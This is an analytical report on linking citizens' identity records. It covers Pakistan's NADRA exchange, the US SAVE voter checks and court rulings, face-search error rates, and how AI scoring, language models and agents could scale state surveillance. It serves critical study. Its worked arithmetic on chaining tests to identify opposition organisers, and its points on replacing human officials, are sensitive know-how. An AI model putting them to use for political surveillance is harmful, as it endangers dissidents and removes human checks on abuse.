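Pakistan is building its data exchange around NADRA's identity records. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Digital Nation Pakistan Act, 2025* (2025) provides for a "data exchange layer" that lets public bodies share and integrate their data, and lets private companies use public data without sharing their own. Agencies keep control of their own databases, much as with Estonia's X-Road. NADRA issues the digital identities and is also developing the exchange, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Govt to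 launch NDEL pilot in December*. ProPakistani's *NADRA Issues Landmark Digital ID and Data Exchange Regulations* (2025) reported that NADRA's board also helped approve the exchange's regulations.

Most of the power over the programme runs through the prime minister, who:

- chairs the National Digital Commission, which sets policy and cannot meet without its chair;
- appoints the heads of the Pakistan Digital Authority, which carries the policy out, and can remove them for recorded reasons;
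- appoints the four independent members of the committee that oversees the authority, who serve "at the pleasure of the Prime Minister".

The commission's other members include ministers, the heads of NADRA and the tax authority, and the four provincial chief ministers, who may belong to rival parties. It reserves no seats for judges, the parliamentary opposition or a privacy regulator. By 2025 an active military officer was running NADRA. Alan Gelb wrote in his preface to Malik's paper that this might be unique among civilian identity agencies.

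The authority can request information from any person or public body, regardless of other laws, if it thinks the information concerns its "smooth functioning". The commission can then order a public body to comply, normally within ten working days. The Act bars courts from hearing challenges to decisions made under it, although Pakistan's higher courts have often heard cases despite such clauses.

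The Act gives way to any law that protects citizens' data. This would be a substantial safeguard if Pakistan had a general data protection law, but Khan (2026) was still calling for one in August 2026, in *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law*. *A Digital Nation Without Digital Rights*, a lawyer's critique (Rafique, 2026), calls the Act's approach "predominantly administrative".

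The exchange is still small. As of December 2024 it had handled no transactions, against a target of 13.3 million by November 2027 (World Bank's *Implementation Status & Results Report* (2025)). By January 2026 it connected seven organisations and had processed 1.2 million transactions, according to Business Recorder's *Digital Economy Enhancement*. X-Road handles that many transactions in about 80 minutes. The government had also issued around 850,000 digital IDs, and an app offered seven kinds of digital document, such as vehicle registrations and family certificates.

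In October 2026 the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, still described parts of the exchange, now called WASL, as yet to come, promising that it would authenticate, encrypt and log every transaction and build in citizens' consent (Dunya News' *Pakistan building digital infrastructure to support inclusive, trusted AI services* (2026)). The government plans to run AI services and a "Super App" for public services on top of it (The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026)). Liang (2026) reported that month in *Pakistan’s Super App ambition faces gaps in digital foundations* that slow construction and low uptake are obstacles to the plan.

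NADRA's records are also spreading by other routes. In October it connected academic records to its Pak ID service (Macdonald, 2026, *Pakistan links academic records to digital ID, expands biometric enrollment*). On 6 November it agreed to give police in Balochistan a system for checking several kinds of biometrics and an application for collecting forensic data, according to Radio Pakistan's *Balochistan Police, NADRA sign agreement to expand digital identity services* (2026). Such tools can help identify bodies, but Balochistan has a separatist insurgency, and human rights groups have long accused the security forces there of making people disappear. The police agreement is directly with NADRA and may not involve WASL, in which case WASL's promised consent and logging would not cover it.

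Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif also wants all federal institutions to use one new data centre, Sky 47, which he described as a "centralised platform" for government data (The Express Tribune's *PM pushes unified national data center* (2026)). This should save money, but it could also weaken the separation between agencies, because a single operator might run the machines that hold all their databases, even if each agency kept legal control of its own.

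### Fewer forms and less fraud

Officials have a good case for joining records, and some of the best evidence comes from Pakistan. Heirs there used to need a court to certify who could inherit. NADRA, the national registration authority, already held records of family relationships, so it built a service that issued 53,000 inheritance documents in ten months without litigation. Women became property owners in 40 percent of the cases. Malik also credits the service with cutting lower courts' caseloads by 30 percent. That may hold for inheritance cases alone, but it is implausible for the courts as a whole, since 53,000 is only about 2 percent of the 2.3 million cases pending nationwide.

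Joining records can also bring people into a welfare scheme. Pakistan replaced the occasional surveys for its register of poor families with continuous updates, checked against NADRA's identity database and sometimes tax, land or utility records. After the change, more than 400,000 households were added to the register, many of them in flooded districts. Officials in Telangana used similar checks mainly to remove people.

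There is less evidence to support the newer promises. Pakistan's government expects the exchange to simplify services and improve tax collection. But by early 2026, the business portal meant to replace paper applications for licences and registrations had not processed a single application, and the wider project had spent only 7.4 percent of its money nearly two years after approval.

### Why each new use costs so little

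Function creep doesn't require anyone to plan it, because a shared number reduces the work needed for each new use of the records. Suppose 30 agencies each have a database. Joining every pair by name would take 435 matching projects, each with its own errors and its own cut-offs for accepting a match. If each agency adds the shared number to its records once, those 30 rounds of work make all 435 joins possible, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. An agency that later finds a new use needs little more than permission and a query.

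Most requests to use the register sound reasonable on their own. A pension office wants to stop paying pensions to people who have died, a tax office wants to find people who own three houses and declare no income, and detectives want to identify a fingerprint. Each agency gets a clear benefit, while everyone loses a little privacy. An official who turns down a request may later have to explain a fraud that the lookup would have caught. As more services require the number, more people keep their records up to date, which makes the register more useful to the next agency.

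During Malik's second term, from 2021 to 2023, NADRA used its data or technology for tax analysis, a census, inheritance, checks on court witnesses and a planned register of sex offenders. It also let people whose fingerprints had worn away prove who they were by answering questions based on their family records, such as a child's name or their mother's age.

In February 2026 NADRA made new uses even easier to add by opening an online portal, Nishan Pakistan, where government departments, banks and telephone companies can sign up for identity checks (ProPakistani, *NADRA Introduces Nishan Pakistan to Strengthen Secure Identity Verification*, 2026). They previously faced "extensive paperwork and repeated approvals", according to the Associated Press of Pakistan. The portal should make access easier to trace, which is an improvement, but the paperwork gave officials several chances to ask whether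 an organisation needed the data.

Other countries have also found new uses for linked records. US officials now run citizens' details through SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, and police in China's Xinjiang region use a platform that draws on many kinds of records to flag people for investigation. Telangana's software moved from the police to the welfare office, whereas critics usually fear that welfare systems will be turned to police use.

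A government can join records easily and still not act on the results for political reasons. Under Prime Minister Imran Khan, NADRA and Pakistan's tax authority combined their data and calculated that 43 million people should be paying income tax. NADRA suggested starting with the 12 million who each owed at least 35,000 rupees, which would have raised about $2.6 billion. Parliament removed Khan in April 2022, and the new government did not carry out the plan. It later gave the work to a private company. Malik, who ran NADRA at the time and is not a neutral source, blames a lack of political will. Telangana's government faced no such political obstacle when it checked whether people who depended on subsidised rice owned cars, perhaps because these people were in a much weaker position to object.

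## Joining citizens' records without a national identity card: the United States

The United States has no national identity card, but nearly everyone who works there has a Social Security number. The government created the number in the 1930s so that employers could report workers' earnings. Banks, tax offices and state agencies later adopted it as a unique identifier in many databases unrelated to pensions. The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps the master file, Numident, which lists each holder's number, name, date and place of birth, citizenship code and any record of death. Officials can use the number to join one person's files. But Numident holds no fingerprints or photographs, so they cannot use it to check that the person presenting a number is its holder, a check that UIDAI can make in India.

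### The Privacy Act of 1974

Americans have argued about joining these files since the 1960s, when officials proposed a computerised "data center" that would combine agencies' records, probably by Social Security number. The plan failed after a public outcry and congressional hearings. Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974, hoping to stop the government from ever compiling "anything resembling a '1984' personal dossier on a citizen". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), because the case depended partly on whether the government had now built what the Act was meant to prevent.

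The Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from disclosing someone's record without their written consent, even to another agency. The main exception is for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency must announce any new use at least 30 days ahead and let the public comment. In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching between agencies, and stated that they did not authorise a national data bank.

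### How SAVE changed in 2025

Congress ordered the creation of Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) in 1986 so that welfare offices could check whether an immigrant qualified for benefits. An official typed in one person's immigration file number, and the system returned their status from the records of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and two other departments. From 2005, some states also used it to check voters, but it could rarely confirm that someone born in the United States was a citizen, because DHS usually had no file on them.

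In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give state election officials a way to verify voters' citizenship, and told the SSA to open its databases to them. DHS launched the new version on 22 May, with three main changes:

| | Before May 2025 | After May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mostly immigrants and naturalised citizens | Also US-born citizens with a Social Security number |
| Records searched | Homeland Security, State and Justice departments | The same, plus Numident |
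| Method of search | One person at a time, by immigration number | Whole lists, by full or partial Social Security number |

Together, these changes now let a state upload its entire electoral roll and get an answer about almost every name on it. SAVE processed about 25 million queries in the 2024 fiscal year and 200 million in 2025, according to Judge Gregory Katsas's dissent in the D.C. Circuit case *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Between January 2025 and April 2026, 27 states ran about 60 million voter checks.

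### One query, from the election office and back

Imagine a Louisiana voter who got her Social Security number as a permanent resident and became a citizen ten years later. A check on her would work like this:

1. The election office enters her name, birth date and the last four digits of her number in a spreadsheet with thousands of other voters, and uploads it to SAVE.
2. DHS automatically sends her details to the SSA, which compares them with Numident.
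3. The SSA tells DHS whether the number, name and birth date match. It adds her citizenship code, place of birth, any record of death and, if it has one, her immigration file number. It also supplies all nine digits of her Social Security number.
4. If the code were "U.S. citizen", SAVE would report this and the check would end. Hers still reads "legal alien, eligible to work".
5. If there is an immigration file number, SAVE searches other federal systems and DHS staff review the results. They would probably find her naturalisation.
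6. If there is no such number, SAVE tells the election office to resubmit the query with one. Election offices rarely have it, so the office has to ask her for proof of citizenship.

In Texas, voters who receive such a letter have 30 days to reply or lose their registration. One member of the League of Women Voters, the civic group that later sued, learned only afterwards that officials had cancelled her registration.

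DHS keeps a record of each check for ten years, as the D.C. Circuit noted. A state that uploads its whole roll therefore leaves the department with a file on each voter, often including a full Social Security number that DHS did not have before. Like UIDAI's authentication log, these files are a by-product of the checks, but they could become useful for other purposes.

### Citizens flagged as foreigners

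Telangana's software confused two men with similar names. SAVE can identify the right person and still report the wrong citizenship status, because the SSA's citizenship code may be decades old and people don't have to tell the agency when they naturalise. These errors therefore fall mainly on naturalised citizens, whereas random typing mistakes would affect everyone. One League member in Virginia tried to update their record before the November 2025 elections and failed.

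DHS warned in an internal document from July 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could produce incomplete or false results, and the SSA cautioned that its citizenship data was reliable only for its own programmes.

The best-known error figure comes from Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. An investigation there found that 25 percent of the voters SAVE had flagged as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. Texas did not dispute this finding in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The error rate among all voters is far lower, since most were never flagged. Among flagged voters, it is probably at least 25 percent, because some of the others may have been citizens whose proof was not on file.

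Texas announced in October 2025 that it had checked more than 18 million voters and found 2,724 potential noncitizens, or about one in 6,600. If the share of flagged voters with proof of citizenship on file was the same statewide as in Travis County, which nobody has shown, roughly 680 of them would have been citizens. Numbers this small would rarely decide a statewide election, though they could matter in a close local race. A citizen wrongly flagged could lose their vote and also face investigation, because Texas said it would refer noncitizens who had voted to the attorney general.

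### Election integrity and privacy

The government's case starts with duties that long predate Trump's order. Federal law bars noncitizens from voting in federal elections and requires states to keep accurate rolls, but states have no complete register of citizens. Florida and three other states sued DHS in late 2024, under the previous administration, because the old SAVE was too limited to help them. The new version can also spare US-born citizens some paperwork by confirming their status without a birth certificate.

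Lawyers for the Department of Homeland Security told the Supreme Court that SAVE disqualifies nobody and only tells states what federal records contain (Department of Homeland Security, 2026). This is true, but the department is still closely involved in the cancellations. The standard agreement requires states to contact every voter whose citizenship SAVE fails to confirm, and some of those voters will miss the letter or the deadline.

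The plaintiffs, led by the League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), object to both the errors and the database. EPIC (2026) argued that DHS had illegally turned a benefits tool into a way to pull personal data from other agencies. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in April 2026 that the expansion would create a "centralized surveillance platform", according to Law360's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2025, since updated).

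Critics also doubt that there is much fraud to stop. Dozens of studies and state audits have found that very few noncitizens try to vote, according to *DOJ asks Supreme Court to let DHS use immigration database* in Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer. James Percival, DHS's general counsel, mocked this argument after the June ruling, asking in effect why the left fought so hard over a problem it thought imaginary (The Washington Times (2026)). But the fewer noncitizens there are on the rolls, the larger the share of voters flagged by SAVE who will be citizens.

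### The June ruling against SAVE

The plaintiffs sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the system that November because they had not yet shown irreparable harm. By the time the case returned for a full decision, Texas had cancelled the registrations of some League members who were citizens. On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs and vacated the new system, leaving the pre-2025 version in place. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave three statutory grounds:

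- **The Social Security Act.** A provision of the Act makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if agencies obtain or maintain them under laws passed since October 1990. The government argued that the plaintiffs could not sue under this provision and that other laws overrode it. It did not argue that SAVE complied with the provision's terms, so the judge treated that point as conceded.
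- **The Privacy Act.** The SSA had collected citizenship data to decide who could work and claim benefits. Sooknanan held that checking voters was not compatible with that purpose, so it was not a routine use. The agencies had also launched the system in May and published the required notices only in October and November, when the changes were already in effect.
- **The Administrative Procedure Act.** This law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. By skipping public comment, DHS and the SSA had failed to consider people who had given the SSA their details, or had not updated them, without knowing that their right to vote might depend on them.

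DHS switched off the new functions, but a second court soon ordered it to restore some of them for four states. In November 2025, while the plaintiffs' case was under way, DHS had settled with Florida and the other three states and promised to let them search by Social Security number and in bulk. On 7 July a federal judge in Florida enforced that promise, although the first court had struck down those functions for the whole country.

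### The appeal court says no

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal. The majority relied heavily on a procedural failure by the government, which had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing and had then ignored the judge's invitation to present them properly.

One of those arguments was that the 1990 confidentiality rule did not cover the SSA's own records, because the agency had issued numbers since the 1930s and collected citizenship data since the 1970s. Another was that states received only a citizenship result, never a Social Security number. The majority replied that the SSA also updates its records under newer laws, and that it sends DHS full Social Security numbers the department does not have. The majority added that even confirming a number someone has supplied might count as disclosing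 it.

On the first point, Katsas reasonably argued that Congress may never have meant the 1990 rule to cover the SSA's core files, because it passed the rule alongside provisions that let other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, start collecting the numbers. His reading of the Privacy Act is harder to accept. He found voter checks compatible with the original purpose because both concern a person's eligibility for something. On that view, "routine use" could cover much of what governments do.

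The majority also saw little urgency, because federal law bars systematic removals from voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. The old version of SAVE remained available for individual checks.

### The Supreme Court lets SAVE resume

On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend Sooknanan's ruling, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. In its unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Court accepted that the plaintiffs probably had the right to sue but found that they would probably lose because of a 1996 immigration law.

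Section 1373 of that law, in Title 8 of the US Code, bars government entities and officials from restricting one another from sending DHS information about someone's citizenship or immigration status, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority reasoned that if nobody may stop the SSA from sending this information, Congress must have authorised the SSA to send it. Otherwise, officials would have to break either the immigration law or the privacy laws. Another part of the section requires DHS to answer states' questions about citizenship. The majority thought that together these provisions seemed to allow a system like the new SAVE and probably overrode the privacy statutes.

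Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Jackson argued that section 1373 restrains people and agencies, not other laws. When the Privacy Act forbids a disclosure, she said, Congress is imposing the prohibition, not an "entity" or "official". The majority called this distinction "illusory" because an official who cites a law to refuse a request is still restricting the flow of information. The dissenters also accused the majority of ignoring real harm to voters, according to Stella in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*.

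Good historical evidence supports the dissenters. In 1999 Justice Department lawyers concluded that section 1373 did not clearly let officials disclose what another federal statute kept secret. DHS kept publishing Privacy Act notices for SAVE for decades, and the League of Women Voters (2025) complained that the government was reading the 1996 law to allow such disclosure for the first time. The same law set up a separate, tightly limited scheme for checking workers' Social Security numbers, which would have been largely unnecessary if section 1373 already allowed such sharing.

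The majority's argument is strongest for the citizenship code. A full Social Security number is less obviously information "regarding" citizenship. The part of section 1373 that requires DHS to answer states also lacks its own "notwithstanding" clause, so the justices had to infer its effect from the surrounding clauses.

In granting the stay, the Court decided only that the government was likely to win and could use the system while the case continues. The stay lasts through the appeal and any later request for Supreme Court review, and ends automatically if the justices decline to hear the case, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26A308* (2026). When the Court acted, the D.C. Circuit had expedited the appeal but not yet decided it. The 90-day ban on systematic removals still applied before the November 2026 elections, though Katsas suggested that it might not cover decisions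 about individual voters.

If the majority's reasoning becomes settled law, the Privacy Act will do little to stop agencies from sending citizenship data to DHS. It could still protect tax, medical or benefit records that do not concern a person's citizenship or immigration status.

SAVE is only part of the administration's plan. A later executive order, in March 2026, called for a list of citizens in each state and changes to postal voting. In August the Supreme Court suspended an injunction against that order too, finding that the states challenging it had probably sued too early (Mealey's, *Split High Court Stays Injunction On Trump Voter Data*, 2026). Sotomayor objected that this "merely postpones" the question of whether the order is lawful, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*.

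### DOGE and the Social Security files

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, sought access to the SSA's files in early 2025. A federal judge in Maryland blocked most of that access, but the Supreme Court restored it in June 2025. That August the SSA's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied Numident to a cloud server without proper security checks. The agency said it knew of no breach.

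In January 2026 the Justice Department told the Maryland court that a DOGE team member at the SSA had signed a "voter data agreement" with an advocacy group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The department said it had not seen evidence that the group received any Social Security data. By then DOGE no longer existed as a central body, according to the government's personnel chief, but the legal dispute continued. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the full Fourth Circuit held in 2026 that disclosing Social Security data is the kind of harm people can sue over, even if they did not know about it at the time.

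### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Taxpayers who are in the country illegally have long filed returns on the understanding that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would keep their details private. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people under criminal investigation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied data on the about 47,000 it could match.

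A judge in Washington blocked the sharing in November 2025. In a separate case in 2026, the D.C. Circuit was more favourable to the government. It held that tax law clearly authorised such disclosures, so the agreement between the agencies merely explained how to carry them out and opponents could not challenge it on its own. Congress had written a specific exception for criminal investigations, whereas the new SAVE had to rely on a general immigration law. But that exception was meant for individual suspects and may not have been designed for a list of more than a million names.

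### Palantir and the use of AI

Palantir sells software that lets an agency search and combine its databases. In April 2025 ICE gave it a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking each case. In May, *The New York Times* reported that several other agencies were using Palantir's software and that the company had discussed work with the SSA and the IRS. Critics inferred that Palantir was building a master database of Americans. The company denies this and says each agency controls its own data.

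Evidence of AI use is firmer for immigration enforcement than for voter checks. A list of AI uses that DHS published in January 2026 includes Palantir software that summarises tips from the public for ICE. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that DOGE staff had fed Education Department data into AI software to look for spending to cut. Neither source shows that officials used AI to join the whole population's records.

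SAVE itself does not seem to need such advanced technology. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes automatic comparisons of names, dates and numbers, sometimes followed by manual review, and does not mention AI or Palantir. The main obstacles to checking a whole electorate were legal and administrative, and DHS removed them in the roughly two months between the president's order in March and the launch in May.

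## What AI adds to linked identity records

Decades ago, computers could already do the kind of matching SAVE does. AI adds more where an exact lookup does not help. Face search can find a stranger's name, predictive software can estimate what someone has done or will do, and language models can interpret text and speech that databases could only store. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also do office work that would otherwise need officials.

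### Finding a name for a face

Face search lets officials use enrolment photographs to identify strangers. The software reduces every photograph in the register (the "gallery") to a template, does the same with a picture of the unknown person, and scores how similar that template is to each one in the gallery. Officials then look at the highest-scoring entries, or only at those above a threshold.

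A search can miss someone who is in the gallery, or raise a false alarm by matching someone who is not in it to the wrong person. A higher score threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. Scores differ between products and do not give the probability of a match, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025).

NIST's largest public test of facial recognition uses a gallery of 12 million people. In the February 2026 results, software from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.06 percent, or about one search in 1,700, according to NEC (2026). That is roughly half the error rate of NEC's 2024 software, which was 99.88 percent accurate with the threshold set to allow three false alarms per 1,000 searches, according to SEN News' *NEC Aces NIST 1:N Test For Facial Recognition Solutions*. A French competitor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026),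 said in August that it ranked first on the same gallery, but gave no error rate.

National registers are much larger. Three false alarms per 1,000 searches of 12 million people implies a false match rate of about 2.5 in 10 billion per comparison. At that rate, the formula for Aadhaar's duplicate check gives a false alarm in about 4 percent of searches against NADRA's 170 million facial images and about 28 percent against Aadhaar's 1.34 billion holders. These figures assume that the stranger is not enrolled and that the pictures are as good as NIST's. A nearly complete register helps the searcher because the stranger almost certainly is enrolled, whereas most passers-by are not in a database of arrested people, so even the best match there is often wrong.

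Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that UK police use to search their national database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The top match was correct in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were among roughly 180,000 reference images. With the match threshold at 0.9, the software found 91.9 percent of these people and produced no false alarms. At 0.8, when the person was not in the database, it produced false alarms in 0.04 percent of searches for white people and 9.9 percent of searches for Black women. Such gaps vary widely between products. In NIST's examples, one algorithm produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, partly because the gallery contained more East Asian women. For another algorithm, the difference was a factor of three.

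The photographs in the British test were sharp and usually well posed, whereas a street camera may catch a blurred face from above. For *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), Cuellar, To and Mehrotra degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a small gallery of 167. As blur increased and resolution fell, misses rose and false matches became rarer. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) warns that blur can also increase false matches, so the effect probably depends on the software and the threshold. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) concludes that no single threshold suits the range of picture quality that police encounter. Cuellar and colleagues still found face recognition considerably more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on poor images.

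Errors in face searches can be serious. US police wrongly jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months because of a face-search result, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

US immigration agents already use face search in the street, through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). NEC supplies the technology, and the app compares faces with passport and visa photographs, among others (Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*). NEC's excellent test score does not show how well the app works in the street at night.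 The app reportedly misidentified one detained woman in Oregon twice (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353*).

People cannot decline a scan by ICE's facial recognition app, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those that match nobody, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to offer a face-search app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police had access by later that month, according to Anderson (2026) in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*.

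Britain has no national identity card, but its passport and immigration databases hold an estimated 150 million photographs. Officials made these searchable by face without telling parliament, according to Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* (2025). Police searched the two databases only 377 times in the first nine months of 2024. A minister confirmed in the Home Office's *Passports* (2026) that live cameras cannot search passport photographs, though the passport office may search them for police in serious cases. *Facial image search requests caseworker guidance* (2025), from UK Visas and Immigration and HM Passport Office, requires staff to decide that each search is lawful, necessary and proportionate before running it. Because a person must approve each request, the number of searches probably stays lower.

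### Scoring people from joined records

Telangana's welfare software tested eligibility with fixed rules, whereas predictive software learns from past cases. A developer might give it the records of 10,000 welfare claimants whom investigators have already checked for fraud. The software finds which facts were more common among the fraudsters, gives each fact a weight, and adds up the weights to score everyone else. An integrated citizen-data platform, which joins many agencies' records under each person or household, makes this easier because the facts are already in one place.

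The scores are only as reliable as the past cases the software learned from. If investigators mostly checked immigrants, those cases will include more fraud by immigrants, even if others cheated just as often. Political loyalty is even harder to predict, because a government has few confirmed examples of secret opponents, and opponents change their behaviour once they learn what attracts attention.

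*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, gives examples from democracies as well as dictatorships. The Dutch government used a secret model called SyRI to look for welfare fraud until a court stopped it in 2020, and the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe wanted to use data to find children at risk. The paper also cites China's police platform in Xinjiang, although that platform relied heavily on simple rules.

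The US Department of Homeland Security lists more than 200 AI uses. ICE accounts for 51 of them, nearly twice as many as it had a year earlier. The department classes 35 of its law-enforcement uses as "high impact", meaning that their output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, according to *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (Nextgov, 2026). *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) describes court records from Maine that show how ICE's data on a person can feed into another agency's screening at the border.

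### Why an accurate test can produce a poor list

Suppose the government of a country with 240 million people, roughly the population of Pakistan, wants to find the 24,000 organisers of an opposition movement. It runs a test on everyone that flags 99 percent of organisers and clears 99 percent of other people. The test finds 23,760 organisers, but it also flags about 2.4 million other people, so only about 1 percent of those flagged are organisers.

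The government could then run a second test on everyone flagged by the first, and perhaps a third on those who remain. If all the tests are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the list improves very quickly:

| Tests run | Organisers on the list | Other people on the list | Share who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23,760 | 2,399,760 | 1.0% |
| Two | 23,522 | 23,998 | 49.5% |
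| Three | 23,287 | 240 | 99.0% |

Each positive result multiplies the odds that someone is an organiser by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 101 after one positive result and are almost even after two.

If a full investigation takes 40 hours, investigating everyone on the first list would occupy about 54,000 people for a year, compared with about 1,060 for the second list. Even a list that is 99 percent wrong is therefore useful to a government that can check everyone on it again. AI could make that second check take very little labor, so critics who point to a system's many false alarms may be too reassured by them.

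The weak point is the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. A second test often makes the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly confirmed 10 percent of the innocent people on the list instead of 1 percent, about 263,000 people would remain, 9 percent of them organisers. If it wrongly confirmed half of the innocent people, 1.2 million would remain, only 2 percent of them organisers.

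*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people pick an innocent look-alike found by face search. In the experiment, 104 students studied a man's face and then looked for him among six photographs, one of which was often the look-alike. Students picked the look-alike in 8 percent of lineups when the software had searched 500 images to find him, and in 20 percent when it had searched 24,000. The experiment was small, with eight suspects, but the explanation is persuasive. A larger gallery yields a closer look-alike, and a face that fools software may fool a person too. The paper also cites earlier work in which more accurate software made human examiners' task harder, because the wrong candidates it returned were more convincing.

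Agreement between several face-matching programs can help show whether a person is in a gallery of stored images. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* found that, for most poor-quality images, checking whether programs agreed on the top match worked about as well as the best similarity threshold, or better. But in a very large gallery, different programs might agree on the same look-alike by chance.

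An AI reviewer that reads the same joined file as the scoring software is even less independent. A second program checking the rickshaw puller's family in Telangana would have seen the same car wrongly linked to their record and might well have reached the same conclusion. To catch the mistake, it would have needed information from outside the file, such as the vehicle registration papers or a visit to the house.

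Real targets can be rarer than in this example. London police scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026 and made 44 arrests, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 39,000 scans. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have produced about 17,000 false alerts. The actual number was presumably far lower, because police compare passers-by with a watchlist rather than with everyone in the country.

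### Reading notes, messages and speech

A database can easily count the people registered at an address, but until recently software could extract little information from a caseworker's note about why one of them had left. Software can now transcribe a phone call, translate it, identify the people and places mentioned, and store a summary under the caller's identity number. An official could then ask in ordinary language which callers had discussed a strike.

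The cost of having staff read files used to protect the people whose words were in them. If a security service had a million case files of 10,000 words each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 370 working years to read them all. A language model could read them once for about $13,000, assuming a price of $1 per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that the KGB never had enough people to read all its reports. "The dust in the archive was itself a form of freedom," Bencherif writes. This is an opinion piece, but its point about labour is sound. AI can make use of records that a previous government collected but never had time to read.

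There is less public evidence of governments doing this to whole populations. Besides software that summarises tips for ICE, Homeland Security's published AI uses include searches of mobile devices, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE is also building a shared data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and already uses 12 AI applications. These examples concern one agency's work rather than everyone's private messages.

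A government also has to obtain the messages and work out who wrote them. Obtaining them is difficult if people use well-encrypted apps. Pakistan's SIM registrations help identify the writers, but relatives share phones. The model may then misclassify messages that contain jokes, local dialect or agreed code words. If it wrongly labelled only one person in 100 as an organiser, it would list 2.4 million innocent people, as many as the test above.

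### AI agents in place of officials

After a name is flagged, an investigator usually opens the file, requests records from other agencies, reads them, questions an employer or a landlord, writes a report and drafts an order for a superior to sign. An AI agent could do most of this except the in-person visits, and many copies could work at once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the general danger that a single determined actor with AI could do harm that used to require a team of experts.

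Officials also act as a check on the people who give them orders. Some refuse, some tell a journalist, and others delay the paperwork. If AI agents had handled DOGE's data transfers and the security reviews, fewer people like Charles Borges, the Social Security whistleblower, might have been able to raise the alarm.

Officials with access to records can also misuse them, as the leak from NADRA's offices suggests. Replacing staff with software could therefore protect people from corrupt clerks, but it could also remove some of the employees who might resist an unlawful order.

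East Germany shows how much labour thorough surveillance once took. The country had about 16.4 million people in 1989. Its secret police, the Stasi, had 90,000 full-time employees, or about one for every 180 residents. Historians usually put the number of informants at between 170,000 and 190,000, or about one for every 90 residents. At the same ratios, a country of 240 million would need about 1.3 million employees and 2.6 million informants.

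AI could do much of the listening, reading and filing, while phones and cameras could collect some of what informants used to report. Guards, drivers and arrest teams would be much harder to replace. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the Stasi's work, this larger country would still need about 130,000 employees. Some of them might still refuse orders, but a ruler could choose them more carefully and pay them better. Whether a ruler could seize or keep power with so few helpers also depends on the army and police.

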